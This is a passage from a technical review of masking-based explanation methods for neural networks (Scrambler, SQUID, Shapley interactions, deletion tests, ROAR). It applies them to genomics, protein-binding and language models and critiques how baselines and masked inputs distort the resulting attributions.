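The 5′ untranslated region (5′ UTR) is the part of an RNA before the main start codon. The cell reads RNA three letters at a time, from a start codon to a stop codon such as UAG. A start codon in the 5′ UTR, followed by a stop codon a multiple of three letters later, forms an upstream reading frame, which usually represses production of the main protein. Repression generally requires both codons, so they combine like a logical AND. If there are two such stop codons, either is enough, which adds an OR.

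Linder and colleagues trained a Scrambler on 10,000 of these regions to explain Optimus 5-Prime, a network that predicts how heavily a cell translates an RNA from 50 letters of its 5′ UTR. For the test they inserted start and stop codons into sequences that had none, and so knew the right answer. There were four sets of 512 sequences:

| Start codons | Stop codons | Overlapping reading frames |
|---|---|---|
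| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

An explanation succeeded if its top-ranked letters included those of every start and stop codon. Nearly all the methods did well with one reading frame, but the Scrambler often did considerably better than the others when there were more. This is because the extra stop codons hid one another's effects when a method changed only one letter at a time.

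However, this criterion doesn't quite fit the purpose of an inclusion mask. One start codon and one stop codon are enough to preserve the prediction, so a mask that kept only the smallest sufficient set would fail whenever the sequence had a second copy of either. In those cases, the Scrambler can pass only by keeping more than that set. In one example, it marked every start and stop codon when λ was 1 but only one reading frame when λ was 10. The test is therefore good evidence that a lenient Scrambler finds redundant elements, which is useful in practice, but the Scrambler doesn't pass by finding a smallest set.

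A strict mask can leave out one of two elements that are each sufficient for a prediction, as it did for a rare mutation in the human gene ETHE1. The mutation creates a start codon inside an existing upstream reading frame. Either element alone is enough to repress protein production, so Optimus 5-Prime predicts that the mutation has no effect. The Scrambler marked both elements with λ at 1, but only the new start codon with λ at 10. That codon is sufficient for repression, but a doctor who saw only the second explanation could easily conclude that the mutation had caused the repression.

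### Too many letters, or only one of several sets

For the ETHE1 sequence, the Scrambler marked ATGA, although the last A doesn't matter. (DNA has T where RNA has U.) Linder and colleagues call this over-interpretation and attribute it to the target. A target of 0.125 bits per position over 50 positions allows 6.25 bits in total, enough to fix about three letters. That is the right number for a lone start codon, but a reading frame requires six letters and a sequence with no relevant codons requires none. No single target fits all three cases. Lowering λ lets the Scrambler depart more freely from the target, but doesn't determine where it should stop.

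Linder et al. correct this by fine-tuning each explanation. Starting from the Scrambler's scores, 300 steps of optimisation lower the scores wherever this doesn't harm the prediction, with no target to meet. The scores can only fall, so fine-tuning can't switch to a different explanation. Fine-tuning removed the trailing A, and in another gene it removed a stop codon that had no matching start. It also worked better than optimising a mask for each sequence from a random starting point, which sometimes got stuck on a poor solution. However, fine-tuning requires an extra search for every input, which training a Scrambler was supposed to avoid.

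Redundancy needs a different remedy, because even a correct smallest set leaves out the alternatives. In a method they call dropout, Linder and colleagues train a version of the Scrambler with random parts of its scores forced to zero and tell it which positions are excluded, so that it can learn to choose others. In a sequence with several reading frames, excluding one start or stop codon made the Scrambler propose another frame. Users can also force a position into the mask and see what the Scrambler adds. Both options let users explore an OR relationship, but only users who suspect an alternative will look for one.

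### Protein pairs

The protein experiments used pairs of proteins designed to bind to each other. The designers built networks of hydrogen bonds into the surfaces where the two proteins meet, so that each protein would bind only its own partner. Linder and colleagues trained a network on about 180,000 designed pairs and a set of random pairings to predict binding, then explained its predictions for 478 test pairs.

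Linder et al. (2022) compared a joint Scrambler, which takes both proteins as input, with a siamese Scrambler, which takes one at a time and so must select positions that matter for any possible partner. The siamese version was better at finding the hydrogen-bond positions, with an average precision of 0.61. The joint occlusion version was better at finding positions that hold the pair together. In a simulation, replacing its eight top-ranked amino acids destabilised the pair by an average of 2.20 energy units more than replacing the others, the largest difference for any method. Both versions explain the same network, so the positions identified as important depended on the Scrambler's input.

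In one comparison, Linder and colleagues used only the positive scores from integrated gradients and from DeepSHAP, a faster approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. Both methods then changed the network's predictions more than the Scramblers did, but the Scramblers still did better on the simulation and on the hydrogen bonds. Linder and colleagues suggest that training on many examples helps a Scrambler leave out spurious signals in the network. This is an advantage for a biologist, but if the network relies on a spurious signal, an explanation that leaves it out is less faithful. Someone checking whether the network is safe to use would want to see that signal.

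### How much comes from the random letters?

Linder and colleagues tested their way of masking by building a version of the Scrambler that sets hidden positions to zero. They also tested methods that fade or blur hidden positions, and SIS (Sufficient Input Subsets), which searches for a sufficient set separately for each input. SIS filled hidden positions with either the average of all letters or randomly resampled letters.

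On the protein pairs, the Scrambler's graded random letters consistently did better than the other masks, and filling positions with averages gave poor explanations. Even with 4 samples per training step, the Scrambler beat SIS with 32. Including training, it also needed about 70 times fewer runs of the network to explain the whole dataset with comparable quality. Linder et al. (2022) also report that L2X and INVASE, whose hidden codes an earlier section described, either overfitted or failed to train properly.

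The comparison with SIS changes both the search and the mask, so it can't show which made the difference. The zero-filling Scrambler is a fairer test because it has the same internal design and almost the same goal, although it can only keep a position or hide it fully. The hydrogen-bond results matter most here because the designers fixed the positions of the bonds without reference to any mask, whereas tests that replace letters at random favour a method trained on random letters.

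### Real letters in unlikely combinations

The Scrambler never gives a network an empty position or a mixture of letters, which removes the most obvious way for a masked sequence to be out-of-distribution. But it draws the letter at each position independently, from the average frequencies in the training data, so a sequence of individually plausible letters may still be implausible as a whole.

Proteins illustrate the difficulty because few sequences of amino acids fold into a stable shape, and random changes at many positions usually disrupt it. The designed proteins also have a pattern that repeats every seven positions and whose starting point depends on the protein's length. Averaging over all lengths would have blurred this pattern, so Linder and colleagues used a separate background for each length. This keeps the pattern but not the relations between particular amino acids.

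Linder et al. describe alternatives that would preserve more of these relations: drawing each letter to fit its neighbours, copying whole sequences from the dataset, or using a generative model. They drew letters independently in all their experiments because the networks behaved well on the resulting sequences.

Linder, Koplik and colleagues (2022) report in *Deciphering the impact of genetic variation on human polyadenylation using APARENT2* that the original APARENT was trained on about 2.4 million artificial sequences containing random letters. Inputs with random letters therefore resemble its training data, which makes the polyadenylation results more trustworthy. But these results are weak evidence about networks trained only on natural genomes, whose training data may have contained nothing like a scrambled sequence.

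### The background is still a baseline

Drawing letters from a distribution, a form of marginal sampling, avoids comparing every sequence with one arbitrary reference, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

The Scrambler may give an important letter a low score if that letter is common in the background. If 90% of training sequences have an A at some position, a score of zero keeps the A 90% of the time, so a high score would change little, even if replacing the A would ruin the prediction. This could matter for polyadenylation, because the main signal is a six-letter pattern, usually AATAAA, and APARENT's training sequences are aligned so that it falls in the same place. A background averaged over such sequences would supply much of the pattern even with scores of zero. This is a milder form of the problem with black pixels and a black baseline.

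The background also isn't neutral, because scrambling can create start codons by chance. If all four letters are equally common, a given three-letter pattern has a 1 in 64 chance of starting at any given position. A 50-letter sequence has 48 possible starting positions, so a fully scrambled 5′ UTR contains 0.75 start codons on average.

In one of the paper's examples, a mutation in the gene TARS2 destroys two upstream reading frames. The fine-tuned mask for the mutated sequence was empty, because random sequences get the same prediction on average. Linder and colleagues treat this as the right answer, and here it probably is, since the mutation removed the repressive elements. But a sequence with one strong enhancing element and one equally strong repressive element could also get an average prediction, and its smallest inclusion mask would then be empty too, as for XOR.

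### A set without its structure

Joint effects influence the Scrambler throughout training, because the network always responds to whole combinations of letters. This lets the Scrambler find start codons that hide each other's effects. However, it outputs only one number per position. That number ranks the position and sets how often its letter is kept, but it doesn't measure the position's contribution to the prediction, and no number describes two positions together.

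As with other optimised masks, you have to run the network again to find out how the selected positions work together. If a lenient Scrambler marks two start codons and two stop codons, its scores don't show whether the network's prediction depends on all four or requires only one start codon and one stop codon, in any pairing.

The scores also lack a sign. Linder and colleagues partly make up for this by training other Scramblers to raise or lower a prediction instead of preserving it. For polyadenylation, this separated elements that strengthen a cutting site from elements that weaken it, consistent with what biologists already knew. It still doesn't show which elements within each group depend on one another.

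### APARENT2: masks for mutations

An ordinary inclusion mask explains a single prediction, not the change in prediction that a mutation causes. In the ETHE1 example, this made a harmless mutation look like the cause of repression. For APARENT2, a more accurate successor to APARENT, Linder and colleagues adapted the mask to explain the difference between two sequences. They look for a small set of positions to keep in both the normal and mutated versions. When they insert each version's letters at those positions into neutral backgrounds, the ratio between the two predicted odds should stay the same. An element that multiplies both odds by the same amount cancels out, so the mask can omit it.

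One mutation in the gene LDHA creates the pattern TGTA, which attracts a protein that helps with polyadenylation. APARENT2 predicted that the mutation would raise the log-odds by 1.36, whereas the median measured effect of mutations that create TGTA was 0.17. The mask pointed to a T-rich stretch further along the sequence. In laboratory measurements, Linder and colleagues found that mutations that create TGTA had larger effects when such a stretch was present (p = 0.005), while other mutations showed no significant difference (p = 0.27).

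In another case the mask marked a second TGTA nearby, which made the new one partly redundant. Laboratory data on artificial sequences with one or two inserted copies also supported this. APARENT2's predictions had a rank correlation with the measurements of 0.86 for single insertions and 0.72 for pairs. The closer together the two copies were, the further their joint effect fell below the sum of their separate effects.

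The masks also explained why some mutations of the main six-letter signal are harmless. The affected sequences contain another copy of the signal, with suitable elements around it, that takes over when a mutation destroys the original. This is the same kind of redundancy as in the example with two start codons, but here the mask includes the backup because it has to explain why the mutation has no effect.

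Much of this evidence is stronger than a deletion test because it comes from measurements of living cells. The masks only suggested which elements to examine. Linder and colleagues established an interaction by comparing mutations with and without a given element, which they could do only because thousands of measured mutations were already available.

### SQUID: fitting the interactions

Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, give interactions a number of their own. Their method, SQUID, fits a simple model to a network's outputs, as LIME does:

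1. Make 100,000 copies of a sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Fit a model that adds up the effects of single letters and, if the user wants them, of pairs of letters.
4. Pass the total through a curve, fitted at the same time, to predict the network's output.

SQUID's curve addresses the earlier problem of two negative words seeming to interact only because a probability can't fall below zero. Seitz and colleagues found a similar limit in a network that predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins. Almost any two changes to a seven-letter binding site reduced the network's output nearly to the background level, so further changes could have little effect. A linear version of LIME did not capture this limit. Its R² on one representative sequence was 0.584, compared with 0.862 for SQUID, which also did better across 50 sequences.

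SQUID's scores for the same binding site varied less across the genome than those of LIME and several gradient-based methods. This consistency is useful if the site works the same way everywhere, but a method could also be consistent because it misses real differences. Seitz and colleagues accept that some of the variation is biological, and they think SQUID separated this variation from noise better than the other methods did.

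Changing only a tenth of the letters keeps the copies closer to the original than the Scrambler's are, and it still reveals redundancy. Each of two start codons has at least one letter changed in about 27% of the copies, so both are broken in about 7%, or some 7,300 of the 100,000 copies. The effects of pairs of letters are harder to estimate. A region of 100 letters has 4,950 pairs of positions, each with nine possible double changes, so there are 44,550 terms to estimate. If the changes are evenly spread, any particular double change occurs in only about 111 copies.

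What counts as an interaction also depends on the model used to explain the network. A model with a curve that levels off can represent two redundant start codons without any pairwise term, because once one has lowered the output to its minimum, the other can't lower it further. A model without such a curve could represent the same redundancy as a negative pairwise term. Both models may fit the network equally well, so a reader needs to know which kind produced the scores.

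### Learned masks for text-like inputs

In *What You Read is What You Classify* (February 2026), Berman, Merritt and colleagues also train a network to produce masks, adapting a method for images to text and similar inputs. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Berman and colleagues multiply the whole embedding by a mask value between 0 and 1, which shrinks it towards zero but keeps the proportions between its numbers.

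Linder et al. (2022) train masks so that the classifier predicts correctly from the masked input but is as uncertain as possible when the mask is inverted. The mask should also be small, and neighbouring tokens should have similar mask values. Together, the first two requirements change how the mask treats redundant features. If two start codons each suffice and the mask leaves one out, the classifier can still predict correctly when the mask is inverted. The best mask therefore keeps both, as long as the penalty on size isn't too high. It also keeps both when they are both necessary, so it finds all the relevant features but no longer distinguishes OR from AND.

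Although the title mentions text, the experiment used DNA. A classifier assigned sequences of 1,500 letters, divided into tokens of six, to one of 4 superkingdoms (broad groups such as bacteria and viruses), 55 phyla and 1,878 genera. These are its accuracies, averaged over classes so that rare ones count equally:

| Input | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
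| With the mask | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| With the inverted mask | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
| With the mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |

The large gap between the mask and its inverse shows that the mask separates useful tokens from less useful ones. But it isn't very selective, since about two-thirds of its values are above 0.5. Tokens with values below 0.5 look unimportant in the explanation, yet the classifier evidently still used many of them, because accuracy falls by 22 percentage points on superkingdoms and 43 on phyla when rounding removes them completely.

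Shrinking embeddings towards zero also brings back the fixed baseline that the Scrambler avoids. Berman and colleagues say that a classifier should assign roughly equal probabilities to all classes when the sequence is fully masked. Theirs didn't at first, because it averages over all the tokens before classifying, so they had to apply the mask again just before that average. This correction requires access to the network's internals, and the resulting explanation describes the classifier with an extra masking step.

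After less than 16 hours of training, the method produced masks for 103,638 sequences in twenty minutes. LIME took 26 seconds for each sequence at each of the three levels, so it would need about three months for the same set on one machine. Berman and colleagues compare the quality of the two methods' explanations only through an example, in which LIME's important tokens were scattered and those in the mask formed continuous blocks. The blocks are easier to read, but they aren't evidence that the classifier relies on continuous stretches of DNA, because the mask's training rewards continuity.

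## Do the newer explanations escape the problems of masking?

Interaction scores are computed from a network's outputs on masked inputs, so a single unreliable output can produce a nonzero score for features that don't interact. Take a network that adds the effects of two features. Its output is 0.9 with both features, 0.7 with either one and 0.5 with neither, so the interaction is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0. Suppose the fully masked input is so unlike the training data that the network outputs 0.1 instead of 0.5. The interaction becomes 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.4. A reader would conclude that the two features are partly redundant, although the network just adds their effects.

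Some errors cancel out. If hiding each feature lowers the output by 0.1 more than it should, the four outputs are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the interaction is 0 again.

| | No masking error | Odd response to the blank input | Extra loss of 0.1 per hidden feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Either one alone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
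| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If the model responds oddly to the blank input, the interaction will be wrong. The leave-one-out scores avoid this problem because they never use that input. However, they will be wrong if each hidden feature lowers the output by the same amount, which doesn't affect the interaction. Shapley values are wrong in both cases.

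Real masking errors are unlikely to be purely additive. When ResNet-50 misclassified a flatworm as a crossword or a cliff dwelling because of blacked-out patches, its answer depended on which patches were missing together. This kind of missingness bias can directly affect an interaction score.

Errors in the network's outputs have a larger effect on bigger groups of features, because the Harsanyi dividend of a group of k features adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. If each output has an independent random error of typical size σ, the dividend's error is about σ·2^(k/2), which is 2σ for a pair and 32σ for a group of ten. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) states that even slight noise in the output can strongly affect interactions among many features, and describes a method that learns to subtract a small noise term.

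A common defence of interactions is that they match the network exactly. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) argues that they are faithful partly because they add up to the network's output however the input is masked. But this property holds for any table of numbers, including one with errors. In the example with the odd response, the dividends are 0.1 for the blank input, 0.6 for each feature and −0.4 for the pair. They reproduce all four outputs exactly, even though the −0.4 is an artefact of the blank input.

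HEDGE is partly protected from masking errors when it chooses its first cut, though not by design. The interactions it compares all include the model's output for the same fully padded text, so an error in that output shifts them equally and leaves the choice unchanged. Errors in the outputs for partly padded texts do affect the choice, because those texts differ between candidate cuts.

### Judging a baseline by its interactions

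Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, use interactions to test whether a baseline is good. They argue that whether a baseline looks reasonable to a person does not show whether it disturbs the network. By their criterion, masking a feature with a good baseline removes all the interactions that involve that feature and creates no new ones.

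Suppose a network recognises a bird's head from the forehead, eyes and beak together. If the baseline blurs the forehead without fully hiding it, some of the combined effect of the three parts remains, and the calculation attributes it to the eyes and beak alone. With a black baseline, hiding all three parts may create a black line that the network responds to as a new pattern.

They also give a numerical example. Let the output be w·(p − 2)·(q − 3), for an input with p = 3 and q = 4. With baselines of 2 and 3, the output is zero unless both features are present, so the only interaction is w for the pair, and each feature has a Shapley value of w/2. With baselines of 1 and 1, the same function produces four terms:

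| Term | Baselines 2 and 3 | Baselines 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank input | 0 | 2w |
| p alone | 0 | −4w |
| q alone | 0 | −3w |
| p and q together | w | 6w |

The Shapley values become −w for p and 0 for q. Ren and colleagues prove that in a product of many features, m wrong baselines can turn one interaction into as many as 2^m.

They therefore look for the baseline that gives the fewest strong interactions. They can't list all the interactions in an image, so they search indirectly. Wrong baselines tend to split one large interaction into many smaller ones, so they train the baseline to weaken the effect of adding a feature when few others are visible.

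To compare baselines, Ren and colleagues measured the total strength of the interactions in randomly masked images, subtracted the strength found in white noise, and divided by the strength in the original images. A low number is better. They used 20 images from each of two collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10):

| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
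| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The mean baseline did well on digits but worst on photographs, which supports the view that no ordinary baseline is safe for every dataset. The learned baseline's lead is less informative because it was trained to reduce interactions, and the test measures that reduction.

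The same circularity affects a test on artificial functions, where the learned baselines gave Shapley values counted as correct for 100% of the features, compared with 83% for the zero baseline and 66% for conditional sampling. The test defined the correct values by assuming that the simplest set of interactions is the true one. One of the functions contains the term −1.98·x₆·(x₄ − 0.94), with both features equal to 1. Ren and colleagues say that x₆ must have a negative score because its coefficient is negative, and count the zero baseline's score of +0.87 as an error. But +0.87 is the correct Shapley value for a comparison with zero, and a person who wants that comparison has no reason to prefer the simpler answer.

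A fairer test used a decision tree for digits, where the correct scores were known from the tree's structure. The learned baseline was correct for 96.8% of the inputs, and the other baselines were correct for about 93%.

The approach also assumes that effects involving few features are usually artefacts. That may suit images, where one pixel means little, but the word "awful" alone can make a film review negative. A baseline trained to weaken such effects could hide a real one. Ren and colleagues also allow each input to have its own baseline, which permits a degenerate solution. If the baseline is identical to the input, masking changes nothing and no interactions remain. Sharing one baseline among many different inputs prevents this.

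### Special tokens in place of words

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* applies interactions to 50 open language models. Each model answers multiple-choice questions in five formats that differ only in details such as "Answers:" and "ANSWERS:", and the paper measures how much the interactions among the words change between formats. In one example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while a four-word interaction that also included "NOT" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

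The study's measure of instability runs from 0, when all strong interactions stay the same, to 2, when they all change sign or disappear. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. When the format changed a model's answer, about half of the strong interactions changed sign and fewer than 7% stayed roughly the same. In the cases examined closely, most strong interactions were unstable even when the answer didn't change.

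This result about language models would be alarming if the interactions were reliable. To measure them, the study replaces words with a special token, which it says removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". Its list of tokens gives little support for that claim, because most of these models have no token that they learned to treat as a missing word. For Llama 2 and Mistral, the study used the token for unknown text. For Llama 3 it used a reserved token, for many Qwen models a token that marks the end of a text, and for four Qwen3 models a token meant for padding images. A question with end-of-text markers in the middle is not ordinary text. BERT performed well with its mask token in earlier tests, but that token appeared constantly in its training.

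The study also cites a proof that only a few interactions should be strong. The proof can't show that the network works effectively on masked inputs, because that is one of its conditions.

Some comparisons between models mix different tokens. The study reports that instability falls as models in a series get larger. In the Qwen3 series, the instability score falls with size except between the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, where it rises from 1.484 to 1.499. The token also changes between those two models, but such a small rise may have another cause, and the general trend doesn't depend on it. The Qwen2.5 models all used the same token, and their scores fell steadily from 1.684 for the smallest to 1.268 for the largest. Mistral-7B also became more stable after instruction tuning, with no change of token.

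Even so, these results could mean either that larger and better-tuned models combine words more consistently, as the study concludes, or that they respond more consistently to odd tokens. Measuring the interactions again with a different masking token would help to separate these explanations. The study also tried 16 thresholds for what counts as a strong interaction, and the ranking of the models barely changed, but this check can't separate them because every threshold uses the same masked outputs.

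The study finds that interactions among many words are the least stable and attributes this to the models' unstable handling of complex patterns. But these interactions would look unstable anyway if small errors grow with the size of the group. The study also splits each output into two parts, one explained by AND interactions and one by OR interactions, and chooses the split that makes the interactions as sparse as possible. This may remove some noise, but a slight change in the outputs could also change which split is chosen.

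The instability is probably not all noise, because models with higher scores also tended to change their answers more often when the format changed. How much of the instability comes from the masking remains unclear.

### Deletion tests mask inputs too

Deletion tests, the obvious way to choose between explanations that disagree, also feed the network masked inputs and can give badly wrong results. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) compares Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight regions of an image, with a random ordering of the pixels. When masking began, the random order lowered the network's score faster, which made it the better explanation by the test's criterion.

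They suspected that, as with Balasubramanian and Feizi's black patches, scattered holes disturb a network more than one large hole does. Results for other methods were consistent with this, since the three that mark scattered pixels always beat those that mark connected regions. To check, they took the top 15,000 to 30,000 pixels from Grad-CAM's ranking, out of about 50,000 in the image, and masked a random selection of them. This lowered the score faster than masking pixels in Grad-CAM's order or in a random order over the whole image. So Grad-CAM had found important pixels, but scattering the masked pixels also made the score fall faster.

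Counting wrong answers instead of measuring the score adds another fault, which Wang and Wang prove can occur even in a linear model. Suppose the right class has a score of 10 and a wrong class has 8. One pixel adds 5 to both classes, and a second adds 3 to the right class only. The first pixel contributes more to the right class, but removing it leaves the scores at 5 and 3, so the answer doesn't change. Removing only the second leaves them at 7 and 8, which makes the answer wrong. A ranking that correctly puts the first pixel above the second would therefore do worse on the test than the reverse ranking.

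A deletion test can also favour a method that masks in the same way as the test. This concern applies only partly to HEDGE, which came first both when the test replaced the top words with padding, as HEDGE does, and when it cut them out. Both versions of the test also differ from HEDGE in leaving most of the text visible, whereas HEDGE scores each word alone. HEDGE's cohesion test needs no filler, but it scrambles sentences, which also gives the model unfamiliar inputs.

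The worry is more serious for the Scrambler because its main test is almost the same as its training. The hydrogen bonds and the inserted start codons are better evidence because their positions did not come from masking.

Interaction methods face the same difficulty when researchers judge them by how well they predict outputs on new masked inputs. In the additive network with the odd response, an explanation that includes the false interaction of −0.4 predicts all four outputs exactly. It therefore scores higher than an explanation that correctly reports no interaction, which must get at least one output wrong. Kang and colleagues evaluated SPEX with this kind of test and with feature removal, but they also compared its interactions with sentences that people had marked, a standard that doesn't depend on masked outputs.

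### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain) to deal with unfamiliar inputs. It removes the top-ranked features from every example in the dataset, trains a new network on what is left and measures the loss of accuracy. Because the new network is trained on masked inputs, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Wang and Wang note that the test needs a new network for every amount of masking.

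ROAR requires a lot of computation, but the more serious objection is that it measures how well other networks do without the features. The network being explained may have used those features differently. Suppose a network relies on "bad" and ignores "awful", but the two words always appear together in the training reviews. A correct explanation ranks "bad" first. After ROAR removes "bad", the new network learns to use "awful" and loses no accuracy, so the test counts the correct explanation as a failure.

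This can easily happen with real models. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that when two features were near-duplicates, the fitted models relied mainly on one of them. ROAR's results are still useful to an analyst who wants to know which information in the data matters. That fits Frye and colleagues' finding that the accuracies of retrained models agree with conditional scores.

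During retraining, the new network can also learn to recognize a class from the pattern of missing pixels if the explanation marks different places for different classes. For example, a hole shaped like sunglasses reveals sunglasses. Accuracy then stays high even if the explanation found exactly the right pixels.

Retraining could remove the false interaction in the additive example, but it would require training a separate network for each of the four combinations of visible features. The resulting interaction would describe how much the two features help four different networks, and a network already in use might combine them differently.

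### Comparing explanations with known answers

Another way to test an explanation is to compare it with something people already know, such as where the object is in a photograph. Wang and Wang show that this can mislead, using a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which each pixel's contribution can be calculated exactly. The pixel with the largest contribution always lay inside a box around the digit, so the explanation scored 100%. They then changed the top-left pixel's weights by the same amount for every class, so that this pixel had the largest contribution. The classifier's answers and its 79.51% accuracy stayed the same, and the explanation was still exact, but its score fell to 0%.

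The comparison is fair only if the network uses the known answer. Jumelet and Zuidema met this condition by training small networks on artificial languages until the networks made no mistakes on the training or test strings. In such a language, the only way to avoid every mistake is to learn the rule, so an interaction method should find the symbols that the rule connects. For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with all the others and noted the right partner's rank. A score of 1 means that the partner always ranked first, and guessing gives about 0.5.

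In the simplest language, the first two symbols must match and the rest are random. With a zero baseline, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 and Shapley-Taylor 0.83. Both scored 1.00 when Jumelet and Zuidema averaged over baselines taken from other strings. But the best source of baselines depended on the method. Measuring the effect of hiding both symbols at once gave a perfect score with correct strings as baselines and 0.53 with incorrect ones. Archipelago scored 0.24 with correct strings and 1.00 with incorrect ones.

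A harder language consists of nested brackets of two kinds, such as "([])", where each opening bracket must have a matching partner. Jumelet and Zuidema then repeated the test on real sentences, using a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. They checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on in the sentence's grammar. These are the scores for the two Shapley-based indices:

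| Replacement for hidden symbols or words | Brackets, Shapley interaction index | Brackets, Shapley-Taylor | Sentences, Shapley interaction index | Sentences, Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.746 | 0.741 |
| Padding token | – | – | 0.668 | 0.708 |
| The other kind of bracket | 1.000 | 0.999 | – | – |
| Drawn separately by frequency | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.714 | 0.704 |
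| Drawn together from real examples | 0.923 | 0.952 | 0.696 | 0.658 |
| Drawn to fit the visible symbols | 0.989 | 0.991 | – | – |

On the bracket task, the zero baseline did little better than guessing, even though the network had learned the rule perfectly. Someone who tried only that baseline might have blamed the index or the network. Swapping each bracket for the other kind worked almost perfectly, but ordinary language has no equivalent swap. It worked for brackets because swapping one of a pair breaks the string and swapping its partner as well repairs it, so the two must interact strongly.

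Conditional sampling did almost as well. It was possible here because the language is small enough to generate every string up to a given length and keep those that match the visible brackets.

On real sentences, the ranking of the baselines reversed, and zero did best for both indices. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that a row of zeros may be a more neutral input for RoBERTa. But they also note that the network may not rely much on grammatical dependencies, in which case a faithful method would score badly. Unlike with the brackets, nobody knows the right answer for RoBERTa. Researchers may therefore be unable to use the results on artificial languages to choose a baseline for real text, which Jumelet and Zuidema regard as a central open problem.

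The tests covered only pairs, and they left out HEDGE and other methods that let only neighbouring words interact. Brackets would be a hard test for HEDGE, because the outer brackets in "([])" match but aren't neighbours.

Imperfect models may also learn interactions that aren't in their training data. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, random forests trained on data with purely additive effects showed small interactions. An unexpected interaction may therefore come from the masking or from the model itself, and we can't tell which by comparing it with the structure of the data. For strongly correlated features, the paper recommends reporting scores from both marginal and conditional replacement.

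### How researchers check explanations in genomics

Few researchers run tests as careful as these. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers that used methods for interpreting machine learning. About 86% of the papers used only one method. Nearly half relied on looking at the results to see whether they made sense, and fewer than 3% tested them in a laboratory. Most reported between one and three successes, typically without mentioning any failures. (One of the authors checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the language model's answers.)

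To find out what such habits conceal, Zhou and colleagues trained three DNA models to predict where five proteins bind, and explained the predictions with five methods. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. Most positions in a sequence matter little and their order is close to arbitrary, so the low correlation exaggerates the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues also compared the top 20 positions from each method. The closest pair of methods had an overlap of 0.494, measured as shared positions divided by all positions on either list. This means that about 13 of the 20 positions on each list were the same, although they describe it as agreement on fewer than half. Other pairs agreed much less.

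They then compared the explanations with binding sites from a database. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive site, the highest-scoring stretch typically overlapped more than half of the site. For SP1 and TBP, which bind in regions rich in particular letters, the overlap was almost always close to zero.

This doesn't prove that the explanations were wrong. A model can predict SP1 binding fairly well just from the large number of Gs and Cs in a region, and a faithful explanation of that model would spread its scores over the whole region. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models use such shortcuts. Their deletion test doesn't settle the matter, because it replaced letters with "N", the symbol for an unknown letter, and so has the weakness it was meant to check for. For SP1 and TBP, the models' confidence stayed high for most of the test under every method. Perhaps no method found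 the important letters, the evidence was spread too widely for any short list to capture, or the strings of Ns themselves led the models to predict binding.

The study also provides little evidence about interactions. One of the five methods, the Categorical Jacobian, measures how positions depend on one another, but Zhou and colleagues averaged its results into one score per position to compare it with the other methods. Its poor results, including a typical overlap near zero for the protein GATA1, therefore apply to those averages and not to the interactions it measures.

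Their recommendations include using at least three methods of different types, reporting results for all test cases, and comparing every deletion test with random masking. The last recommendation should also require the random masks to be as scattered as the explanation's own, because scattered holes can disturb a network more than connected ones. Agreement between several methods is weaker evidence if they all use the same baseline, because they may share its errors.

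For laboratory tests, Zhou and colleagues advise choosing targets at random from the whole range of scores (including low ones), registering the choice in advance, and publishing the failures. Tests in living cells are free of masking errors, so they would provide strong evidence about the biology, but weaker evidence about the network, which may have made its predictions for other reasons.
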